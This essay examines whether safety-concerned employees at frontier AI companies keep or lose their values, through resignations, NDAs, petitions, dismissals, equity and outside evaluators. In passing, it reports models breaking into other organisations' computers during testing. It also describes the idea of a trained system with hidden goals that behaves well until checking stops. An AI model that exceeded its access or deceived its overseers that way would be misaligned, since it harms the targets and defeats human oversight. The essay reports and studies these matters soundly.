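In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team until May 2024, when both resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

*OpenAI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reproduces the farewell statements of Sutskever and Leike, which differed sharply. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman six months earlier, wrote that he was confident OpenAI under Altman would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". A month later he founded a competitor called Safe Superintelligence. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".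 Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to do the same kind of research, so he apparently kept his aim.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the team, later said in an interview that OpenAI had broken its promise of computing power. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, that promise had been key to recruiting many people. Those recruits were in a similar position to the physicists whose bomb was given a new target after they joined, except that the recruits could see the change and nobody stopped them from leaving.

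Daniel Kokotajlo left the best evidence of what he wanted when he joined. Before he came to OpenAI in 2022, he had worked for research groups focused on long-term AI risks, and in 2021 he had published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He later said he had joined hoping the company would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable. He left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about the company's culture began before November 2023, and that the removal of three safety-minded directors that month "sealed the deal". His aim had stayed the same, but he no longer believed OpenAI was a good place to pursue it.

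### Silence tied to shares

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. For many employees this equity was worth more than their salary, and they could sell it only when OpenAI organised a sale, so the company still had power over people who had signed and left.

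Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. He valued the equity he expected to lose at about $1.7 million, roughly 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and it released most former employees from the agreement. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity, but he expected to lose it when he refused, which makes his refusal far better evidence of his values than any farewell message could have been.

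The terms also show how easily people bound by an agreement can appear content. Until May 2024, a former employee who never criticised OpenAI might have had no complaint, or might have signed them. A friendly farewell like Sutskever's was just as hard to interpret, because outsiders did not know what he had agreed to.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

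### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led an Anthropic team that researched safeguards against misuse of its models. He left on 9 February 2026 and posted a letter saying the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organisation. He planned to study poetry and practise what he called courageous speech.

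Taken literally, this describes people who still hold their values but are constrained in acting on them, since people cannot struggle to act on values they have lost. But Sharma gave no examples, so his letter is not evidence that Anthropic did anything specific wrong. The letter came two weeks before the company dropped its promise to pause, and he did not publicly connect the two.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a guest essay for the New York Times, she wrote that she had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would create, but had slowly concluded that OpenAI no longer asked the questions she had joined to help answer. She feared that advertising based on what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs could manipulate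 them in ways nobody yet understands. She did not think advertisements were wrong in themselves.

Hitzig's case shows that insiders at the same company can have quite different purposes. Someone who joined OpenAI to prevent human extinction might have regarded the advertisements as a side issue, or even as useful income. Hitzig and Sharma both implied that their employers had failed to live up to values they themselves still held. That may well be true, but neither published their aims when they joined, so readers have to rely on their recollections.

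### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

Journalists gave different numbers of signatures because the website kept accepting them. On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures. The next day Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200. Notebookcheck found 1,293 on the morning of Thursday 30 July, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted 1,324 a few days later.

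The first-day list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. If Anthropic already had about 5,000 employees, roughly one in ten had signed. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, was one of them. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text. Joseph wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down.

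The signatories' comments varied widely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building things smarter than people without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz, of Google, worried that his own company was contributing to the race. But Jeremy Hadfield, of Anthropic, did not think the pace was dangerous yet, and Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. A signature therefore shows that someone wanted the option of slowing down, but it is much weaker evidence of how worried they were.

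Signing the petition was hardly an act of rebellion. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei signed it, and Anthropic publicly supported it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, did not give their names. They may have feared their employer, a future employer or strangers on the internet.

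No current OpenAI employee signed the June 2024 letter by name, whereas the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the new one. However, the earlier letter had criticised how the companies treated their own staff, while the new one made no demands of any company. Its signatories wanted a government to arrange restraint for everyone, which an executive could support without changing the next day's plans. Physicists who advised governments had similarly found it easiest to keep making the objections that officials could use.

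### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon, 27, had signed the July statement. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

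He had spent three years on pretraining at the two companies, making models more capable. No public evidence shows that he entered the field to make it safer. He is more like Kate Adamala, who stopped working on mirror life after learning of its dangers, than like Kokotajlo.

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers often chose moderate words for the press and expressed fear in private. If he is right, many leaders of AI companies understate the danger in public, whereas sceptics usually suspect the companies of exaggerating it to advertise their products.

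He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners. He thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have started to vest two months later, but still held equity in OpenAI.

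Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct". He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

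Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that companies kept building AI systems because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He added that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

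Hubinger's reply is good evidence that concern can survive inside a company, because there is a record of what he thought before he joined. In 2019, while he worked at a research institute devoted to AI risk, he and several colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They described how training might produce a system with goals of its own, which could behave well until its makers stopped checking. In 2026, he still considered the problem unsolved and potentially fatal, though he had been at Anthropic for more than three years, longer than it took Gusterson to lose his dread of the bomb at Livermore.

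Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, working at an AI company for a long time does not generally make people less concerned. But Anthropic hired most of its early staff from the AI safety community, so its senior employees may have been more concerned when they arrived.

It is unclear from this whether their concern changes what Anthropic does. Hubinger and Marks don't reject the company's strategy or its main reason for continuing, and their view of the danger is close to that of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. A company whose leaders share a worry can tolerate employees who voice it. George Ball warned about Vietnam for years in much the same circumstances,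 and the escalation continued.

In those months, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' computers during testing, and Amodei called for a slower pace in the same month that Coxon resigned. But the break-ins alone might have led to both the pauses and Amodei's call. Nolan also reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. To show that worried employees made a difference, one would need a decision they wanted that put the company at some disadvantage, and records showing that their objections were the reason for it.

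In November Coxon told an audience at Stanford that the companies gave only "lip service" to slowing down, to appease employees and prevent a mass exodus (Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). This is one person's opinion of the companies' motives. But if he is right, the companies fear losing their worried employees, who have so far left one at a time and have more power than they have used.

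Coxon thought protests aimed at companies were less effective than national politics, and said he still felt he was "shouting into the wind". But he told technically minded students that they had about a year to contribute at the frontier companies before AI took over its own improvement.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) collected the company's first statements. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and broken "the trust essential to our work". It did not say what the information was.

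The researchers responded with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident of July. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody had given him further details.

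Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. On 9 October OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

These accounts are partly compatible, since the researchers may have broken a rule about information, as OpenAI says, while trying to help an evaluator whom the company had invited. The accounts mainly conflict over why OpenAI dismissed them, and outsiders have seen neither the material nor the investigation's findings. All three researchers clearly still cared about safety. They had signed the July statement under their own names, and their letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent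 safety monitors inside the company.

Aschenbrenner had given a similar account of his dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024. He said he had sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak, and had later shared a document about safety with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI treated sharing the document as a leak and denied that his complaint to the board had led to his dismissal.

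In both disputes OpenAI objected to where information had gone, not to how alarmed the employee was. Hubinger, at a different company, told millions of people that the risk of extinction was above 10 per cent and kept his job. Employees seem able to express frightening opinions quite safely, but giving outsiders the details needed to check those opinions seems much riskier. If so, these companies permit the kind of speech that is hardest to act on.

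The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. Nobody outside the company can measure any such effect, although the physicists at Los Alamos who kept quiet to protect their careers had less evidence that speaking out was risky.

### From safety work to growth

It is harder to find people who moved from making AI safer to making it more powerful and said so. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela was OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, responsible for reducing catastrophic risks. By July 2025 he was its Head of Recruiting, after a three-month internship writing code for AI in healthcare, according to his biography on the page for OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025). His predecessor, Aleksander Madry, had moved to research on AI reasoning in 2024, although OpenAI said he would still work on safety. Both men now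 helped the company grow or improve its models, but that is weak evidence that their values changed, since a recruiter who worries about catastrophe might try to hire others who share that worry.

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and has received much of its money from funders concerned about AI's risks. In April 2025 they announced Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate all work. Some of their former supporters felt betrayed. But Erdil and Barnett had already argued publicly that catastrophe was less likely than many safety researchers believed, so the funders may have misunderstood the founders' aims from the start.

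Many shifts from safety work toward capabilities work are probably too small to announce. In a debate over whether people should take safety jobs at OpenAI, one commenter doubted that the company would ever order a dedicated safety researcher to work on capabilities. The commenter argued that it would not need to, because the difference between the two kinds of work is often unclear and employees have strong reasons not to fight over marginal cases. The commenter compared this to talking with someone who steps closer whenever you step back, so that you must either make a scene or accept the distance they want.

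The difference is unclear partly because safety research can make AI more useful. Leike helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, which was meant to make them follow people's intentions but also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract a hundred million users. A researcher could therefore contribute a great deal to the race while staying on the safety team.

### How a company can change when nobody in it does

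A researcher at OpenAI, writing before the dismissals of October 2026, described a company where hardly anyone's values drifted. Many people who feared that AI could cause human extinction refused to join. Those who joined and cared a great deal often became very stressed and left, largely for that reason. Most of those who left had felt sidelined or unhappy rather than being pushed out. The company had roughly doubled in size every year the researcher had been there. New recruits from Google and Amazon brought their old employers' habits and formed little "googletowns" and "amazontowns". Most of them, like most people anywhere, saw their work as just a job.

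This is composition change, and an invented example shows how quickly it can happen. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees are seriously worried about what it is building. Each year, 25 per cent of the worried employees and 10 per cent of the others leave. The company doubles in size every year, and 20 per cent of its new hires are worried.

At the end of the first year, 45 of the worried employees and 36 of the others remain. To reach 200, the company must hire 119 people, about 24 of them worried. That makes about 69 worried employees out of 200.

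| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Worried employees | 60 | 69 | 98 |
| Worried share | 60% | 34% | 24% |

The worried share has fallen by more than half, although nobody has changed their mind. There are also more worried people than before, so a manager could truthfully say that the company had never employed so many. In general, if *p* is the worried share in one year, the share in the next is

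0.11 + 0.39 × *p*

Repeating the calculation brings the share down towards 18 per cent, slightly below the share among new recruits, because worried people leave faster.

Hiring accounts for nearly all of the fall. If worried employees left no faster than the others, their share would still drop to 38 per cent after one year and 28 per cent after two. If they went on leaving faster but made up 60 per cent of recruits, their share would drop only to 58 and then 57 per cent. In a company growing this fast, hiring affects what employees believe far more than resignations do. Resignations can still matter more than these figures indicate, because those who leave may be the senior people whom others listened to.

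One reader objected that the researcher's account made this sound too natural, since OpenAI did not begin as an ordinary company whose staff had no strong views about their product. The reader argued that if worried people avoid applying because of how the company treats safety, and those already inside feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered them out, whether or not anyone planned to. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the resulting mix of employees would be the same whether or not the company was to blame.

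Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, as did William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both signed the letter of June 2024. Each such move raises the share of worried employees at one company and lowers it at the other, but leaves it unchanged across the industry. This may partly explain why Coxon found the danger better understood at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

### What the figures can and cannot show

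To test whether a company shifted because its workforce changed, researchers would need to survey its employees every year, anonymously but with a code linking each person's answers over time. They could then work out how much of any change in the average came from people who stayed and changed their answers, and how much came from differences between those who left and those who arrived. Surveying people who had turned down job offers would show how much sorting happened before people joined. The survey should also ask what people would sacrifice, such as how long a delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk, because the law students who gave up public-interest careers had hardly changed their opinions of what lawyers ought to do.

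No frontier AI company has published such a survey, and the available figures are much cruder. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI had gone from about 30 people working on AGI safety to about 16, and said that those who focused on it were "increasingly marginalized". That is a steep loss for a fast-growing company, but the figures are a former employee's estimate of a loosely defined group, and some of those who left may have done similar work elsewhere.

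In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still at the company at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI. In the invented example, 66 of the original 100 employees would remain after two years, which is close to OpenAI's figure. But many other combinations of departure rates would give the same total, and SignalFire did not ask anyone whether they were worried. People may equally have preferred Anthropic for its products or because they expected its shares to rise.

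Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent. When the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10 per cent. The survey covered published researchers in general and did not track which jobs they took. The July 2026 list of signatories, however, names hundreds of employees and their companies, so in five years anyone could check which of them still work there and ask whether they would sign again.

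## 2023 to 2026: the argument over joining, and the precautions people take

Effective altruists and AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether people who fear AI should take jobs at the companies building it. They disagree about what insiders can achieve and how the job will affect the people who take it.

### The case against joining

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks that people who join a frontier company to influence it are deceiving themselves and should quit. She argues that the company influences them instead, because one worried recruit cannot redirect a thousand people who owe their investors a return and are racing their rivals. In 2016, however, she favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, which was then small enough for them to shape its culture. She believes that chance was gone by the time ChatGPT showed how valuable the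 product was.

Elmore is at least as worried about people outside the companies. Those who want a job at one, or have friends there, become reluctant to say in public that AI is dangerous. She expects that if every worried employee left, the companies would barely change, but the AI safety movement would speak more clearly.

Rogero made a fuller case in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025), written for software engineers who had asked for advice. Rogero argued that managers don't need to order anyone to stop working on safety, because they can use most safety research to improve the product or justify building the next model. Someone who hoped to steer the company would have to reach a position of influence, avoid adopting the company's outlook on the way up, push it to act against its commercial interests, and survive the backlash. If each step had an even chance of success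 and none affected the others, about one person in sixteen would manage all four. That might still be worth trying if the other fifteen did no harm, but Rogero thinks their work would speed up AI.

Many who defend joining want to do safety research on the strongest models or to understand how companies build them, which is a more modest aim than steering the company. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, someone about to join a safety team gave being "close to the action" as a reason. Others point out that insiders can warn the public with more authority.

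A boycott would also change who works at the companies. In the invented company described earlier, worried employees fell from 60 to 24 per cent of the staff in two years. If no worried people had applied, the share would have fallen to about 8 per cent. Elmore would not mind, because she thinks worried employees make no difference. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether they change decisions, and the public record so far contains no clear case in which they forced a company to accept a serious disadvantage.

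### Advice that became more cautious

The best-known guide to the question is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good with their careers. The original and the August 2024 revision both conclude that "it's complicated", but they warn against different things.

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the company from inside | One of three main advantages | A possible bonus, but probably not a big reason to join |
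| Pressure on one's own judgement | A risk, but less important because companies were increasingly concerned about AI | One of three main drawbacks |
| Jobs outside safety | Avoid certain ones, such as marketing, unless you feel "awesome" about the company | Avoid the vast majority, on the same condition |
| The companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem "reasonably inclined towards safety" | Specific doubts about OpenAI |

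The charity's staff explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a post announcing the revision, that events in the intervening year had made them more concerned. The new text cites the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the resignations from OpenAI's superalignment team and the agreements that silenced departing staff. The guide has had no comparable overhaul since, and it still presents Anthropic's scaling policy as an example of good leadership, although the company has dropped the policy's commitment to pause.

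80,000 Hours recommends these jobs mainly to people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. The advice is sensible, but applicants have to judge their own sensitivity, and few people think of themselves as easily swayed.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years studying AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in the double digits. He wrote that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let Anthropic or its competitors try.

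He joined because he thought the work suited him unusually well and might be the best way he could help. After years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he also wanted to see how they worked. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He argued that a particular person's work there could be worthwhile even if the company did more harm than good. But he accepted that an employee by default strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so anyone claiming to be an exception needs a specific reason.

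Carlsmith's case is harder to dismiss than the one Elmore attacks, because he did not expect to win the company over. He was wary of any plan that required Anthropic to seriously harm its commercial success. He also thought that only the race argument could justify trying to build superintelligence, and he noted how easily people abuse it when they want "to be part of the action".

### Who influences whom

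One person who replied to Elmore hypothesized that people overestimate their influence on others and underestimate how much others influence them. The commenter added that nearly everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, even though the total influence people exert must equal the total they receive.

The sum is right, but even when it balances, a newcomer's views can change much more than the company's. Suppose a recruit starts 100 points away from twenty colleagues on some scale of concern about AI, and each conversation moves both people one point closer. After talking to everyone once, the recruit has moved 20 points and each colleague has moved one. The colleagues' combined movement equals the recruit's, but the recruit has given up a fifth of the original difference while the company has hardly changed. This happens because the recruit is outnumbered, even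 though everyone is equally suggestible. Still, one point might matter a great deal if the colleague who moved was the chief executive.

Psychologists have found more support for the second half of the hypothesis than for the first. In 2008 Jessica Nolan and colleagues reported that Californians rated their neighbours' behaviour as the least important reason for saving energy at home, yet their beliefs about what their neighbours did predicted their own behaviour better than the reasons they ranked higher. But the same year Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake found that people asking for help underestimated, by as much as half, how likely others were to agree. People may therefore have more influence than they think, at least over small favours such as filling in a stranger's questionnaire. Asking a company to delay a model is a much bigger request, because the delay can cost it a lot of money.

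Neither study followed anyone into an AI company, and the research on police recruits and students found little change in their values. Elmore's claim that the influence runs entirely one way goes beyond the evidence, as does anyone's certainty that they will be immune to it.

### Records, critics, permission and savings

Publishing one's views before joining guards against changing gradually and then misremembering where one started. Carlsmith had already written at length about how AI might take over. Such records help outsiders detect change, or the lack of it, as Evan Hubinger's 2019 paper does, but they do little to prevent people from changing. Hans Bethe published his moral objections to the hydrogen bomb in early 1950 and offered to help with it that summer. Carlsmith declined to promise that his views would not move towards his colleagues', since his colleagues might be right. Readers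 can use his earlier writing to see whether he has changed his mind, but they will have to judge whether he had good reasons.

One precaution against socialisation is to keep in touch with outside critics. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep talking to some people whose income doesn't depend on the company's success. The evidence that this helps is indirect, mainly that migrants' values changed measurably while those of police trainees, who kept their old friends, did not. Matthew Meselson had a post at Harvard, which kept him outside the weapons programme he was advising on. A friend who gets an employee to argue against the company is probably more useful than one who tells them to be careful, since in the bargaining experiments described earlier, listing the weaknesses in their own case helped people much more than a warning about bias.

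Freedom to publish guards against constrained conduct, and Carlsmith negotiated that freedom before he started at Anthropic. The company must approve what he writes about his work there. He can write about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He foresaw that social pressure and lack of time might still lead him to say less publicly. His terms also protect opinions better than facts, because they do not cover confidential information, which outsiders would need to check a warning.

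People who can afford to leave have one less reason to stay against their judgement. In its original guide, 80,000 Hours recommended savings worth at least 6 to 12 months of expenses, and Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough to leave comfortably. Law students with more debt were somewhat more likely to give up public-interest careers, so financial pressure probably matters. Savings protect people from hardship but do little to reduce the attraction of shares worth many years' salary. Daniel Kokotajlo had to resist that attraction when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, because he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing.

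### The question about equity

One commenter asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic. The commenter wrote that someone who might judge a model unsafe to train or release should not stand to lose huge sums by saying so.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. But he did not want to turn down so much money casually. He could donate some of it, and he valued the freedom it would give him and the chance to help his family and perhaps raise children. He decided to accept the shares for now, keep thinking, and give them up later if that seemed right.

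This answer was candid, but it postpones the hardest part. The physicists at Los Alamos also had sensible reasons for postponing the question. Shares are easiest to refuse before a person has received any. If they rise in value, giving them up will cost more, and the person deciding will have spent longer among colleagues who kept theirs.

In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee defended holding equity. The employee had pledged half of it to charity and had never noticed it affecting a decision, even when arguing for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people do not notice everything that influences them, and the bargaining experiments support that reply. The employee thought friends, status and living in Berkeley or San Francisco distorted people's judgement far more than equity did. That may be true, but it is a reason to guard against those influences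 as well as equity.

Pledging shares to charity changes the conflict of interest but doesn't end it. According to the same employee, Anthropic gives three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half their equity. Suppose such a person holds $8 million in shares and pledges half, and the company matches the gift in shares. Charities are due $16 million, and the employee keeps $4 million. If the share price then halves, the employee loses $2 million instead of the $4 million they would have lost without the pledge, but the charities lose $8 million. A conscientious person may be less suspicious of their wish to protect the charities' money than of a wish to protect their own.

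Selling the shares and buying something unrelated to AI would remove more of the bias, and refusing them would remove nearly all of it. However, nobody has compared the judgement of safety staff who hold shares with that of staff who don't. The employee also pointed out that colleagues have pledged so much to similar causes that one person's refusal barely changes how much those causes would gain from Anthropic's success.

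### A good tripwire and a bad one

A personal tripwire guards against moving the limit each time one reaches it. An employee might write:

> I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously.

This one would be easy to explain away. The company will always have a safety team, a new policy or a worried chief executive to point to, and the employee's idea of what counts as serious may have changed along with everything else. A better version would be:

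> If the company releases a new flagship model before an evaluator that owns no shares in the company has published a report on the model, I will resign within 30 days and say why. Two named friends with no stake in any AI company will decide whether this has happened, and only they can grant an exception.

Anyone can check whether the company has released the model and whether the report exists. The promise specifies an action and a deadline, and the people who interpret it will not lose a salary. It still has gaps, because the company could publish a token report the day before the release or do something worse that the employee didn't think to mention. The friends can also embarrass the employee but cannot force them to resign.

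Carlsmith's conditions are closer to the first version. He would see a strong reason to leave if he could not do roughly the public writing he wanted "given my other priorities", but a new job changes people's priorities. He also wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, but he did not say what would show that it was time.

Holden Karnofsky has given a reason to leave such conditions vague. He said he could not name a level of capability at which he would stop, because in doubtful cases the decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. Rogero observes that there will probably be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious, so a would-be whistleblower may wait for better evidence until it is too late. Karnofsky's point is a good reason to allow exceptions, but the risk of waiting too long is a good reason to have someone other than the insider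 grant them. No study has followed employees who set such conditions for themselves, but Anthropic's dropped promise to pause suggests that the main weakness is that those bound by a condition can rewrite it.

### Arrangements that bind the company

While personal precautions protect individual employees, Anthropic has also tried to protect its purpose through its ownership structure, Fortune reported in October 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. This guards against directors who would profit from putting growth before safety.

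The trust has no end date, but its powers can change. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' votes count towards it, the supermajority would need their votes. It is also unclear how the trust would fare in a real conflict, given that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman but could not keep him out.

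The seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share owned by their holding company. Outside investors therefore cannot force the founders to put profit first, but they also cannot remove founders whose values have drifted. The arrangement lapses only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so the founders largely decide how long it lasts.

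Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The pledges weaken the financial motive, but by less than 80 per cent, because a founder who owned 1 per cent of a company worth a trillion dollars would still keep $2 billion. The pledges don't reduce the wish to win or to stay in charge. The founders can delay the gifts or change their minds unless they have bound themselves legally.

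Outside evaluators could check claims that insiders have a motive to believe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

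According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, Anthropic had the right on this occasion to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry in a race, but the redactions meant that readers had to trust METR on the points that mattered most.

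OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

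Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the terms did not meet Altman's promise. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

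Both companies invited their evaluators voluntarily, and either company could end the arrangement. In September, Gyges (2026) complained in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The later terms give METR more freedom to publish, but only a law like the one Dario Amodei has proposed would prevent a company from dismissing its evaluators.

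Outside critics can lose their independence through donations as well as social ties. AI employees have pledged large sums, and some of that money may go to groups that study or criticise their employers. A group that received it could lose income by urging Anthropic to stop. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky, who is now at Anthropic, co-founded the charity's largest funder. There is no evidence that this has softened the charity's advice, which became more critical of AI companies in 2024.

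A legally binding pledge to give to charity does not solve the problem, because the donor can usually still choose which charity. A critic that offends its donors may lose its next grant even if every donor keeps their pledge. Donors could reduce this pressure on critics by selling their shares before giving, committing the money for several years, and letting someone with no stake in AI choose who receives it.
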